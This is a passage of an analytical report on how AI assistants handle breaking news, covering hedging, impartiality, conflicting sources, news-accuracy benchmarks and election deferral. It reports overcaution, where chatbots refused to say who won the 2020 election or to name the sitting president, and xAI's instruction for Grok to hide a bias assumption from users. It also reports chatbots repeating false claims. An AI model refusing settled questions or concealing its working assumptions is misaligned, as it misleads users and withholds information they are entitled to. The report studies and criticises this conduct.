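Finally, the benefit of hedging has to outweigh the harm of making people doubt true statements. In the medical results, a first-person hedge raised accuracy by 8.4 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by 3.0 points when it was right. If both kinds of mistake matter equally, hedging helps overall only when more than roughly 26% of the hedged claims are false. For the impersonal hedge, the threshold is about 43%.

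In the example of 100 early claims, 20 were false, so hedging all 100 would do slightly more harm than good. Hedging only the 40 that rested on unnamed sources would help, because 18 of those (45%) were false. These thresholds come from medical questions and could be quite different for news. They should also be much lower when a false claim could ruin someone's life.

A common objection is that people stop noticing hedges that appear everywhere. This is plausible, but the experiments can't confirm it, because participants saw only a handful of answers in one sitting. The objection applies mainly to general disclaimers and hedges on every sentence. A hedge remains informative if the assistant hedges only where the sources are weak.

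Another objection, better supported by the evidence, is that hedging an established fact misleads people. The "conflicting" reports of Kirk's death are a clear example, and in the medical experiment hedges led readers to miss some right answers. An assistant should therefore drop a hedge once good evidence arrives as readily as it adds one when evidence is missing.

### Probability words and plain statements

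US intelligence analysts use a fixed vocabulary for likelihood. *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, sets out two equivalent lists of terms.

| Term | Alternative | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
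| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

Analysts must not combine a likelihood and a confidence level in one sentence, because likelihood describes how probable an event is, while confidence describes how strong the basis for the judgement is. An analyst might think the minister is likely to leave office by Friday but have low confidence in that judgement because it rests on one source. Even professionals struggle with the distinction. According to National Intelligence University, the 2007 version of the directive did not define confidence levels, and agencies used them inconsistently.

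Fixed terms make it possible to check an assistant's stated confidence. If "likely" always means 55% to 80%, anyone can collect the assistant's "likely" claims and see whether 55% to 80% of them came true. But ordinary readers don't have the table of definitions in front of them. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015) warn in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* that the language of uncertainty can itself cause confusion. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an AI's answer 52% of the time when it began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 68% of the time when it began "I'm fairly sure it's", though few people could say which phrase is stronger.

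Percentages would remove the ambiguity, and US defence intelligence experimented with them in two of its main report series in 1976, according to an article published by the CIA. But an assistant that gives a 70% chance that the minister has resigned would need a history of similar claims to justify the number, which would otherwise be a guess that looks precise.

When describing past events, an assistant should usually state what is known and what isn't. "One newspaper reports that she has resigned, and her spokesman denies it" is more informative than "she has probably resigned", because the reader can see why there is doubt and what would remove it. Probability words are more useful for predictions, such as whether a government will survive a confidence vote.

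Plain statements can become a way to avoid answering. A user who asks whether the minister has resigned may want a judgement as well as a list of reports. The ODNI directive tells analysts not to avoid difficult judgements just to reduce the risk of being wrong. If the newspaper has an excellent record and the denial is carefully worded, the assistant can say that the report looks credible and explain why.

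The directive also requires analysts to put the main message first, identify gaps in their information, say what new evidence would change their view, and explain how a judgement differs from an earlier one. These practices would suit an assistant too. On 11 September 2025, an assistant could have written: "Charlie Kirk is dead. Officials have confirmed that someone shot him at Utah Valley University yesterday. Police have not named a suspect, and they have released the two people they detained. Any name you see online is unconfirmed until police or prosecutors announce it." Grok would also have needed to tell any user who had seen one of its earlier denials, "I told you yesterday that he was alive. That was wrong."

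## Impartiality in disputes over facts and values

An answer can cite its sources properly, hedge in the right places and still favour one side. Suppose a police officer shoots a man dead at a protest. The police say the man pointed a gun at the officer, and two protesters say he was holding up a phone. If an assistant writes that the police "confirmed" the gun while the protesters "claim" it was a phone, it favours the police account, even if it links to both.

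Impartiality means applying the same standards to every party in a dispute, whoever benefits from the result. An impartial assistant requires as much evidence for claims by the police as for claims by protesters. It can still conclude that one side is right, just as a referee can fairly penalize only one team if only that team committed fouls.

### Neutral tone, equal space and false balance

Even wording that avoids praise and blame can help one side. American police departments often announce an "officer-involved shooting", which leaves out who shot whom. "A police officer shot and killed a man" is just as calm and more informative. Calling the death a "murder" claims too much if no court has yet considered whether it was one.

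Giving each side about the same number of words suits a summary of a debate between two candidates, but not every dispute. If people disagree about whether a man was holding a gun or a phone, and clear footage shows a gun, an answer that gives half its length to the phone theory will mislead readers. This is false balance, which means presenting positions as equally well supported when the evidence clearly favours one. Newspapers did this for years when they paired climate scientists with people who denied that human activity was warming the planet.

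An assistant can also treat an open question as settled, for example when dozens of news sites repeat a police press release and it counts each site as a separate source.

### One shooting, several kinds of question

Two hours after the shooting, with no footage of the man's hands yet public, people might ask an assistant any of these questions.

| Question | What would settle it | What the assistant can say now |
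| --- | --- | --- |
| Did a police officer shoot the man? | The police and the witnesses already agree | Yes |
| Was he holding a gun? | Footage, or a weapon recovered at the scene | What each side says, and that no independent evidence is public |
| Did the officer break the law? | The facts about the gun, then prosecutors and perhaps a court | What the law requires, and which facts are missing |
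| Was the protest violent? | Video and injury records, plus agreement on what counts as violent | What people threw or broke, and who reported it |
| Should police carry guns at protests? | Evidence alone can't settle it | The main arguments, and any relevant research |

Suppose police have shot a man at a protest and it is not yet clear whether he had a gun. A user who asks "Was the shooting justified?" is asking about facts, law and values at once. If the assistant replies that people disagree, it makes the whole matter sound like a difference of opinion, even though whether the man had a gun is a question of fact. If it replies yes or no, it has guessed at the facts and chosen a moral standard for the user. It would do better to say what the law allows, explain that the answer depends heavily on what the man was holding, and add that some people object to armed police at protests regardless.

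Even the last question in the table is partly factual. Researchers can study whether armed policing leads to more deaths at protests, but their findings won't settle how to weigh officers' safety against the freedom to protest.

### What models do when sources conflict

Models have difficulty distinguishing these kinds of dispute. *DRAGged into Conflicts* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) uses 458 questions, with an average of about nine search results each. Trained annotators decided how the results related to one another, and the researchers defined a suitable response for each case. The table shows how often Gemini 2.5 Flash, in "thinking" mode, responded suitably.

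| How the sources relate | Suitable response | Ordinary prompt | Classifies the conflict first | Given the correct label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| They agree | Answer plainly | 78.4% | 74.7% | 90.1% |
| They give compatible partial answers | Combine them | 83.3% | 83.3% | 94.7% |
| Some are outdated or wrong | Give the current, correct answer | 74.2% | 75.8% | 80.3% |
| They hold conflicting opinions or report conflicting research | Describe the disagreement neutrally | 36.2% | 73.3% | 87.9% |

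When opinions conflicted, the model often gave only one view or leaned heavily towards it. When the sources agreed or some were merely out of date, its mistakes were often to hedge or offer several possible answers. So instructing it to be more balanced on every question would improve some answers and worsen others.

Having the model classify the conflict first doubled its score on questions where sources held conflicting opinions, but lowered it slightly where the sources agreed. Even the best model classified the conflict correctly only 65.3% of the time. The models are now old, and the questions were not about breaking news. Only five of the 458 questions involved misinformation, so the test provides little evidence about how models handle deliberate falsehoods.

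The dispute over the gun doesn't fit any of the categories well. At most one account is right, but nobody outside the police can yet show which. "Conflict of opinion" makes a factual question sound like a matter of taste, and an assistant that calls one account misinformation has to decide who is lying. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) more simply classes retrieved evidence as sufficient, insufficient or contradictory. "Contradictory" fits the dispute at two hours, and it distinguishes "the witnesses contradict the police" from "I found nothing about a gun".

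Sources in different languages can also conflict. *X-MADAM-RAG* (2026) tests systems on questions for which Chinese and English sources support different answers. A system should preserve the disagreement rather than silently choose one answer. For example, after a shooting abroad, the local press may have interviewed witnesses while English-language reports carry only the police statement.

Telling a model to be balanced may not help much. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, had three models write reports on 100 contentious subjects from conflicting sources, then measured the share of each report's claims that some sources supported and others contradicted. For GPT-5.4-Mini, the share was 51.3% with no special instruction and 50.2% with detailed rules about hedging, attributing claims and noting conflicts. For Qwen3-32B, the detailed rules raised the share from 53.9%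 to 55.8%.

Liu and colleagues suggest that the scoring method may partly explain why the detailed rules had so little effect. The method can count each sentence as a commitment to one side, even in a passage that a newsroom would consider good practice, such as "The police say he had a gun. Witnesses say it was a phone."

Checking a finished answer for conflicts looks more promising. In a multiple-choice test built around common misconceptions, Liu and colleagues told each model where its sources disagreed and let it answer again. Among the questions with conflicts, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite corrected 37 of its 50 wrong answers and changed only 5 of its 171 right answers to wrong ones. GPT-4.1 mini corrected only 16 of its 43 wrong answers. In one case, a model correctly answered that chewing gum is legal in Singapore and that only importing and selling it are illegal, then changed its answer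 because several authoritative-looking pages contradicted it. Counting the sites that repeat a police statement carries the same danger.

### How NewsBench measures neutrality

*NewsBench* is the largest recent attempt to grade assistants on political impartiality. It comes from Forum AI, a start-up co-founded by Campbell Brown, a former head of news partnerships at Meta. Senior journalists, policy experts and intelligence professionals wrote the standards, and other specialists applied them to sample answers. Forum AI then tuned AI judges to reproduce the specialists' verdicts and used those judges to grade about 12,500 answers to 3,135 prompts. About a third of the prompts concerned current events.

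The standard for neutrality depends on the type of question. If a user asks for the case against gun control, the assistant should make that case. If the question contains a loaded premise, the assistant should correct the premise without adopting the opposing view. Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* gives the example of two prompts, "voter ID laws protect democracy" and "voter ID laws threaten democracy". ChatGPT agreed with whichever one it received. Grok took the right-wing position both times. Claude and Gemini discussed both claims without endorsing either.

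| Model | Passed on neutrality | Had no false claims | Source quality (out of 100) | Direction of slanted answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.0% | 75.4% | 78.8 | Left, 4.9 to 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 82.2% | 58.9% | 81.5 | Left, 12.7 to 1 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.5) | 74.8% | 91.1% | 74.3 | Left, 15.5 to 1 |
| Grok 4.3 | 70.1% | 57.1% | 73.7 | Right, 4.2 to 1 |

The last column covers only answers that failed on neutrality and leaned clearly in one direction. Claude's ratio is more lopsided than Grok's, but Claude failed much less often. Neutrality and accuracy are also separate qualities, since ChatGPT made the fewest factual mistakes but ranked third on neutrality.

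### Why experts agreed less about facts

To see whether the standards were clear, Forum AI had experts grade the same items independently. It measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance. On the final test items, alpha was 0.83 for the type of source, 0.72 for neutrality, 0.69 for whether a government controls an outlet, and 0.65 for the direction of political lean, but only 0.39 for whether a claim was true.

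This seems backwards, since people expect more agreement about facts than about fairness. Most of the disagreement was about how strictly to read a claim. One item was "Most states openly say the UN Security Council's structure has a serious legitimacy deficit." Two experts with the same knowledge of the Security Council can disagree about whether "most" and "openly" are too strong. The experts were instructed to mark a claim false only if evidence clearly contradicted it, so each had to decide what counted as a clear contradiction.

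The neutrality raters, by contrast, followed a flowchart that settled many of the difficult choices in advance. Their agreement shows that experts can apply Forum AI's definition consistently, but not that the definition is right. Forum AI says that reasonable people could draw the lines elsewhere.

The low figure also looks worse than it is. Forum AI chose the test claims so that 20% were false. If two raters each call a fifth of the claims false, they will agree on 68% of them by chance, and an alpha of 0.39 means they agree on about 80%. Disagreeing on about 20% is still a lot for a task that resembles ordinary fact-checking.

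### Small error rates in long answers

On average, 4.3% of the claims in a Claude answer were false, and an answer contained about 17 claims. If each claim had an independent 4.3% chance of being false, about 53% of answers would contain at least one false claim, because the chance that all 17 were true would be 0.957 to the 17th power, or about 47%.

| Model | Claims per answer | False claims | Answers with an error, if errors were independent | Answers with an error, as measured |
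| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT | 13.9 | 0.85% | 11% | 8.9% |
| Gemini | 11.5 | 3.07% | 30% | 24.6% |
| Claude | 17.0 | 4.30% | 53% | 41.1% |
| Grok | 19.0 | 3.62% | 50% | 42.9% |

For every model, the measured share of answers with errors is lower than it would be if errors occurred independently. The errors cluster, so some answers have several and others have none. One bad page or misunderstanding can make several sentences wrong. Differences in answer length also account for some of the gap. A user who catches one false claim therefore has good reason to doubt the rest of that answer.

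The length of an answer also affects its accuracy. Grok made fewer errors per claim than Claude, but its answers were longer and slightly more of them contained an error. On a breaking story, an assistant that gives only the three facts it can support will mislead fewer people than one that adds a page of background.

### Objections to NewsBench

Forum AI keeps its full flowcharts private. It describes the types of question and some of the principles, but outsiders can't tell which rule a failed answer broke. That is a serious weakness in a test of neutrality, because people will argue about the rules. Publishing the rules might let companies train their models to pass, but Forum AI could release them and keep the prompts secret.

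The AI judges are another concern. The fact-checking judge ran partly on GPT-5.5, the model that ranked first on factual accuracy. The neutrality judge ran on Claude Opus 4.6, the predecessor of one of the models it graded. A judge that shares a model's mistaken beliefs may miss its errors. The fact-checking judge could search the web, which reduces this risk, but the published agreement scores pool all the companies' models, so they aren't enough to rule it out. The fact-checking judge also tended to reject claims that experts accepted. Senior fact-checkers reviewed more than 200 of these cases and found that 60% were correct rejections or ambiguous. The rest were mistakes, so the true error rates may be somewhat lower than the table shows.

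Some labels are open to dispute too. NewsBench labels Al Jazeera as state-controlled, along with Russia's RT and China's CGTN, but not the BBC or Deutsche Welle, and Al Jazeera disputes this. Experts agreed less on this label in the final test than during development, when alpha was 0.93. The choice affects the results because Al Jazeera covers the Middle East heavily and 35% of the answers about foreign policy cited at least one outlet with the label.

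Forum AI's most quoted finding is that 90% of answers about US elections were flawed. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) repeated the figure. An answer counts towards the 90% if it fails on accuracy, political slant or sources, and some of those failures are much worse than others. The share of election answers that contained a factual error, nearly 36%, is more informative and serious in itself. Forum AI also has an interest in showing that AI companies need outside evaluators.

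### How much attention each party should get

An answer can also be biased in whom it mentions. In *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models*, Damião, Almeida and colleagues (2026) used automated browsers to query four search engines in the week before the European Parliament and US presidential elections of 2024. They also questioned Copilot and ChatGPT. A typical question was "who should I vote for", and none named a party or politician. The researchers counted which parties and politicians the results mentioned.

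In five European countries, the radical right's share of Google's political mentions was 30 percentage points above its share in the polls and 17 points above its share of media coverage. ChatGPT mentioned the radical right more than polls or past election results would justify, but not more than the media did. It also gave Green parties more attention than most benchmarks would predict. In the United States, 83% of the issues in Google's results mattered more to Republican voters. Excluding the economy, which matters to nearly everyone, the figure was 62%.

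These results may not contradict the leftward slant in NewsBench, because the two studies measure different things. Damião and colleagues counted mentions without recording whether they were favourable, so an assistant could mention a radical-right party often and criticise it every time. They also had only 205 chatbot answers, and the ChatGPT model they used had no web access, so their evidence about search engines is much stronger.

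Whether ChatGPT over-represented the radical right depends on the benchmark. A party could deserve attention based on its votes, seats, press coverage or presence on the ballot, and each choice favours some parties over others. For a voter comparing parties, listing all of them is probably fairest. For a breaking event, none of these benchmarks works well. After the shooting, the police chief and the witnesses should come first because they have information or responsibility, while a party with a third of the seats may have nothing to add.

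### Rules from companies and the US government

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 version), which sets out how the company intends its models to behave, tells the assistant to rely on evidence for factual questions. On moral questions such as euthanasia, the assistant should generally give context without taking a stance. Where there are several perspectives, it should present the strongest case for each and allocate attention "proportionately to their level of acceptance and evidential support". It should also avoid "false neutrality" where no valid opposing view exists.

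A widely accepted claim can conflict with the evidence. For example, most of a country might believe the police account of the shooting while the footage contradicts it. The separate rule for factual questions implies that the assistant should rely on the footage, but the document would be clearer if it said so.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes objectivity as a default that users and developers can override with explicit instructions. It also promises that the company will never intentionally compromise objectivity through hidden instructions in ChatGPT. That promise doesn't cover other companies' products built on the same models, where users may not know that a developer has asked for a partisan voice. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), an update in August 2026 clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises, which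 matters for questions like "Why did police shoot an unarmed man?"

OpenAI has also tested its models for political bias. *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views* objects that the company never defined bias. OpenAI instead tested for behaviours such as expressing personal opinions, amplifying a user's emotional language and presenting only one side of a contested topic. These are sensible checks, but an assistant could avoid all of these behaviours and still demand more proof from protesters than from police.

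*Claude's Constitution* is Anthropic's final authority on how its models should behave, though the company acknowledges that they don't always follow it. The constitution asks them to give accurate information on politically sensitive subjects and to present several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. Fortune (2025) reports that Claude's standing instructions also tell it to use neutral terms, not volunteer political opinions, and be able to pass an "Ideological Turing Test" by describing a view so well that its supporters would recognise it as their own.

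Anthropic tests impartiality with pairs of requests from opposing political positions, checking whether both get equally good help. Fortune reports scores of 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4. The choice of grader also affects the results. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that Claude was more likely than another AI grader to fail a pair when both sides received help but one got deeper arguments.

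Paired tests suit questions of value, but they can reward false balance on questions of fact. Suppose one user asks for proof that the man had a gun and another asks for proof that he did not. Once clear footage is public, the assistant should not give both users equally persuasive answers.

xAI took a different approach in the instructions for Grok that it published in July 2025. They told the model to look for sources representing all parties, to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased, and not to mention this assumption to the user. Some suspicion of commentary is healthy. But a model can easily extend it to reporting, and in Hagar's experiment, telling models that a user distrusted mainstream media led them to cite more sources with misinformation. Keeping the assumption from users is harder to defend, because they can't allow for a bias they don't know about. Another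 line told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. xAI removed it within days, after Grok had posted antisemitic messages.

The US government set its own standard the same month, in the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It applies to language models that federal agencies buy, and requires them to be truthful and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. That is a good rule for breaking news. The order also requires models to be neutral and nonpartisan, but its example of an ideological dogma is diversity, equity and inclusion, a cause associated with the left. A company that wants to keep federal customers could reasonably conclude that a leftward slant is riskier than a rightward one.

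### Should an assistant say which account is better supported?

One argument for assessing competing claims instead of only listing them is that otherwise anyone can turn an established fact into a dispute by denying it. For more than two weeks in 2018, Saudi Arabia denied that Jamal Khashoggi had been killed in its consulate, and an assistant that only listed claims would have given the denial as much space as the evidence against it. Such a list also gives most users little help in deciding what to believe. The assistant has to use some judgement even to write the list, because it chooses which account comes first and which details to include. If it states its judgement, users can question it.

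The case against an assistant judging which account is right is strongest in the first hours. The police hold the body-camera footage and decide when to release it, so their account may have the most support simply because they control the evidence. Officials' early accounts can also be wrong, as the killings in Minneapolis in January 2026 showed. Models make many factual errors, and in NewsBench their slanted answers mostly leaned the same way for each product. Readers of a newspaper that misjudges the shooting can find another paper that got it right, but a popular assistant may give millions of people the same mistake in private conversations, where no rival or editor will see it.

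These objections are good reasons not to judge an account by the number of pages supporting it or the rank of the speaker, but they are much weaker reasons not to describe a specific piece of evidence. An assistant should therefore say which factual account is better supported when it can name evidence that the party who benefits doesn't control, such as bystander video or an admission that hurts the person making it. On questions of value, it should set out the arguments on each side and let the user decide, unless they ask for one side's case.

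An AI assistant can check its answer for bias by reversing the parties. If an officer shot a protester and the assistant accepted the officer's claim that the protester was about to fire, it should ask whether it would have accepted the same claim, on the same evidence, from a protester who had shot an officer. If not, it should rewrite the answer.

Two hours after the shooting, neither account passes this test, and the assistant should say so: "Police say he pointed a gun, and two witnesses say he was holding a phone. I have found no independent evidence for either account. Police have not released body-camera footage." Suppose reporters have verified videos from three bystanders by the next morning. The assistant should then change its answer: "Three videos show a phone in his hand when the officer fired, which contradicts the police account." The videos may not settle the separate question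 of whether the officer could reasonably have mistaken the phone for a gun.

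## When to decline, wait or refer the reader elsewhere

At 9:30 p.m. on election night, with 60% of the ballots counted, someone asks an assistant who won the race for governor. No source has the answer yet, so the assistant has to defer, which means declining to answer, waiting for confirmation, or sending the reader to a better source.

| Form of deferral | What the assistant might reply |
| --- | --- |
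| Refusal | "I can't help with questions about elections." |
| Partial answer | "Nobody has won yet. Alvarez leads Brandt by 30,000 votes, with about 60% of ballots counted." |
| Notice of change | "These results are changing quickly. I last checked at 9:28 p.m." |
| Referral | "The state's results page has the live count," with a link |

A good reply could combine everything in the table except the refusal, which contains no information about the race. Refusal makes sense when any answer would do harm, such as when someone asks where a suspect's family lives.

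Refusing to answer a settled question can mislead. In 2024 some chatbots would not say who had won the 2020 presidential election, according to the Brennan Center, a policy institute at New York University. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* reports that when testers asked Claude about alleged fraud in Georgia in 2020, it called the matter "a complex political issue". Several official reviews had already upheld Biden's win. These models are long out of date, but the problem isn't specific to them. A user who gets this kind of reply may reasonably conclude that the result is still in doubt.

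### NewsGuard's count of refusals and false claims

NewsGuard, which rates news sites, has tested leading chatbots regularly since July 2024. According to its *AI False Claims Monitor*, each edition uses ten false claims from the company's catalogue. Testers ask every chatbot about each claim in three ways: a neutral question, a leading question, and a malicious prompt designed to produce misinformation. With ten chatbots, that makes 300 answers. An analyst marks each one as a debunk, a non-response or misinformation.

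NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that between August 2024 and August 2025, chatbots' non-responses fell from 31% of answers to zero, while answers that repeated a false claim rose from 18% to 35%. NewsGuard calls this "a structural tradeoff". Chatbots gained web search and stopped declining questions about the news, so they began answering from unreliable pages.

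The rate was lower in the next year's figures, at just over 28% for 11 chatbots in NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026* (2026). NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — May 2026* (2026) covers the same number of chatbots and claims, but its public summary gives no rate.

NewsGuard's scoring suits old falsehoods better than breaking news. Every claim in the test is provably false, so debunking it is always the right answer. An hour after an event, the best answer may be "one newspaper reports this, and I found no confirmation". NewsGuard would probably mark that as misinformation, because it treats repeating a claim with a caveat the same as repeating it without one. It counts "I do not have enough context to make a judgment" as a non-response, which it also treats as a failure.

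Two-thirds of the prompts are leading or malicious. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* defends them as realistic, because some people want a chatbot to confirm what they already think and others want help spreading propaganda. That's fair, but with this mix of prompts, 35% is not the share of false answers an ordinary user would get. The wording of a prompt also affects the score. In an April 2026 audit of Mistral's assistant, Le Chat, the error rate was 50% across all the English prompts, while leading prompts produced false claims 60% of the time, according to The Decoder's *Mistral's Le Chat spreads Iran war disinformation*.

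NewsGuard's commercial interest in selling its data to AI companies applies here too.

### Did answering more cause the rise?

Other editions of the monitor make NewsGuard's explanation look too simple.

| Edition | Repeated the false claim | Non-response | Debunked it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July 2024 | 30% | 29% | 41% |
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% |
| September 2024 | 18% | 20% | 62% |
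| November 2024 | 27% | 18% | 56% |
| December 2024 | 40% | 22% | 38% |
| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% |

August 2024 was an unusually low starting point for false answers, since NewsGuard's first edition had found a rate of 30% a month earlier. From July 2024 to August 2025, false answers rose by 5 percentage points and debunks by 24, so most of the non-responses that disappeared seem to have become correct answers.

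The rates of non-responses and false answers don't reliably move in opposite directions. In NewsGuard's September 2024 edition, the non-response rate was 11 percentage points lower than in August, but the rate of false answers had not increased. Both rates rose between the November and December editions. In July 2025, the chatbots declined only 5% of the prompts and repeated false claims in 20% of their answers, about the same share as in August 2024.

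A drop in refusals does not easily explain Perplexity's record. According to The Decoder, Perplexity debunked every claim in August 2024, so it had no refusals to reduce, yet a year later it repeated false claims almost half the time. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that over the same year, Gemini's rate of repeating false claims rose from 7% to 17% and Claude's did not change.

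The ten claims also change with every edition, and each accounts for a tenth of the answers. If NewsGuard replaced two claims that every chatbot debunks with two that every chatbot repeats, the rate would rise by 20 points, more than it rose from August 2024 to August 2025.

In June 2025, during the war between Israel and Iran, social media users shared flight-tracking screenshots that supposedly showed a Chinese military cargo plane entering Iran. Talbot and Olson (2025), in *AI False Claims Monitor*, report that six of the 11 chatbots repeated the story as fact six days after it appeared. Britain's Telegraph and an Australian news site had also carried it. An assistant could have referred users to the airline, Cargolux, which had denied the story on its website, and to the tracking service, whose flight history showed no such flight.

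NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) suggests that the next month's better result may reflect a quieter month for news, which gave fact checks more time to appear. The amount of breaking news may therefore explain as much of the change as the chatbots' willingness to answer does.

Answering more often must have added some false answers, because a chatbot that declines to answer can't repeat a false claim. Finding out how many would require testing the same chatbots on the same claims on the same day, with and without the option of declining.

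Whether the chatbots got worse overall depends on how much more harmful a false answer is than no answer. NewsGuard (2025) also reports a broader failure rate, which counts false answers and non-responses equally and fell from 49% to 35%. Suppose instead that a false answer does *w* times as much harm as a non-response. The total harm per 100 prompts was then 18*w* + 31 in August 2024 and 35*w* a year later. By this measure, the chatbots got worse, at least on these claims, if *w* is more than about 1.8.

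### From refusing to answering with a link

In June 2021, Google began showing a notice above the results of some searches: "It looks like these results are changing quickly." The notice explained that reliable sources can take time to publish on a new topic, but Google left the results in place.

Google was stricter with its chatbot. In December 2023 it announced limits on election questions for Bard (later renamed Gemini) and for AI answers in search. During 2024 Gemini told people who asked about candidates to try Google Search instead. The restriction went too far, because Gemini would sometimes decline to identify the sitting US president and vice president, as TechCrunch reported in March 2025.

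Google made a narrower exception for AI Overviews. In May 2024, after some of the summaries gave absurd advice, Google's head of search, Liz Reid, wrote that the company aimed not to show them on hard news topics. Google still withholds summaries on some breaking stories. Xu and colleagues got summaries for some trending political searches in spring 2026, though not all of those searches were about hard news.

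On election night in 2024, ChatGPT told people who asked for results to check news sources such as AP and Reuters. OpenAI later said that about two million responses on election day and the day after had included this message. Perplexity instead displayed live results using AP data. If the data feed works, showing users the count is more helpful than telling them where to find it.

By the November 2026 US midterms, the main assistants were answering most election questions, and many added a link to an official or specialist source. The table is based on the companies' statements to the Washington Post and the newspaper's own observations, published in October.

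| Company | How it handled election questions |
| --- | --- |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT answers many questions with a link below to a partner's verified information |
| Anthropic | Claude adds a similar link, and a partnership supplies official voting information for each state |
| Google | AI Mode answers, and Google says its systems check claims against trusted data |
| Amazon | Alexa answers from sources such as AP and Ballotpedia, but Amazon paused its voter guides after the Post's test |
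| Microsoft | Copilot answers, and Microsoft said it was looking into the errors the Post found |

OpenAI and Anthropic both partner with Democracy Works, a nonprofit that collects voting information. There is a lot to collect because the United States has more than 10,000 election jurisdictions, according to the group's *Democracy's AI-Fueled Information Challenge*.

### What voters got before the midterms

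Voting rules are a good test of deferral because an official answer usually exists and a mistake can make someone lose their vote. For the ISD study *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) put 2,400 prompts to six models in June. They wrote 15 ordinary voter questions and five leading ones for each of ten states, and asked all of them in English and Spanish.

In English, 71% of the answers to ordinary questions were accurate and complete, 16% left out something a voter might need, 6% were outdated and 6% were wrong. These add up to nearly all the answers, so the models almost never declined. GPT-5.5 did best, with 89% accurate and complete, and Meta's Muse Spark did worst, with 61%. In Spanish, the average share of accurate and complete answers fell to 55%, mostly because of omissions.

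Many of the errors involved rules that had changed. In Arizona, a voter whose ballot signature doesn't match the one on file has five calendar days after election day to fix it. Every model except Gemini gave the old limit of five business days. In 2026, a voter relying on that answer would have thought the deadline was Tuesday 10 November instead of Sunday 8 November. De la Fuente and colleagues write that the models often gave definite answers without warning that a rule had recently changed or depended on circumstances. If an assistant finds two deadlines and can't tell which is current, it should give the earlier one and the county election office's phone number.

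The models did worst when they cited nothing, probably because they had not searched. Only a third of the answers without citations were complete. An assistant that hasn't searched should say so and link to the state's election site.

The test has limits. ISD chose states with recent changes and disputes, and ran each prompt once. It also tested every model except Meta's through developer interfaces, which may have lacked some of the companies' election safeguards.

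For *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026), the Washington Post asked six chatbots for guides to the races at an address in every US county, and analysed more than 3,000 of the guides. The chatbots didn't name the address's congressional district in 48% of the guides, and named the wrong one in 22% of the rest. Overall, about 11% of the guides had the wrong district and 41% had the right one.

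ChatGPT, Google's AI Mode and Perplexity made the fewest mistakes about districts because they usually didn't name one. Claude and Alexa+ were wrong about the district for more than one address in five. In one guide, Claude wrote "Here's what I can confirm" and then listed two candidates for Wyoming's Senate seat, but one was running for state treasurer and the other for superintendent of public instruction.

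Most chatbots warned users or sent them to a state lookup tool, but often did so below hundreds of words of partly wrong information. Jevin West, who co-founded a misinformation research centre at the University of Washington, told the Post that people should check official sources, "but that's not where consumers are going". He considered the separate links under ChatGPT's and Claude's answers a step in the right direction.

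AI assistants can become more accurate without consistently referring readers to official sources. States United, a nonprofit that works on election rules, examined nearly 1,000 answers from ChatGPT and Google's AI between autumn 2025 and winter 2026. According to CyberScoop, the error rate in follow-up tests in Arizona, Pennsylvania and Michigan fell to zero, but the answers linked to a state election website less than 40% of the time. ISD still found errors in the same three states in June, perhaps because it asked about more complicated rules.

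### When a race is over

These tests took place before the votes came in. On election night the most useful source is often AP, which collects vote counts from local officials across the country and declares winners.

AP declares a winner only when its analysts conclude that no trailing candidate can catch up. It doesn't name "likely" winners, call a race before voting is due to end, or declare a winner just because a candidate concedes or claims victory. The analysts look at how many ballots remain, where they come from, how people cast them, and how similar areas have voted. They also use a large survey of voters, which can let them call a lopsided race early.

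Suppose Alvarez leads Brandt by 30,000 votes with 50,000 ballots left to count, each for one of the two. Brandt needs more than 40,000 of them, or 80%. If they come from counties where she has been winning 55%, she has no realistic chance of winning. If 200,000 ballots were left, she would need just over 115,000, or 57.5%. She could get that share from postal ballots in a city where she is popular, so the race would still be open even though Alvarez's lead is the same.

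AP waits to call very close races. In 2020 it did not declare Joe Biden the winner in Georgia until 19 November, 16 days after the election, when the state had finished counting the ballots by hand. Until then, "AP has not called the race" was an accurate and complete answer to anyone who asked who had won.

An assistant shouldn't call a race itself from a vote count it found online. It can't reliably estimate which ballots remain, and the count may be an hour old. If AP has called the race, the assistant should name AP and give the time of the call, because official certification comes later. If a candidate claims victory before AP calls the race, the assistant should report that as a claim: "Alvarez has declared victory, but AP has not called the race."

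### Weighing an answer against its harm

A simple rule is to answer when the expected benefit is greater than the expected harm. Let *p* be the probability that the answer is right, *B* the benefit if it is, and *H* the harm if it isn't, both compared with giving no answer. Answering is worthwhile if *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*H*, which means *p* must be greater than *H*/(*B* + *H*).

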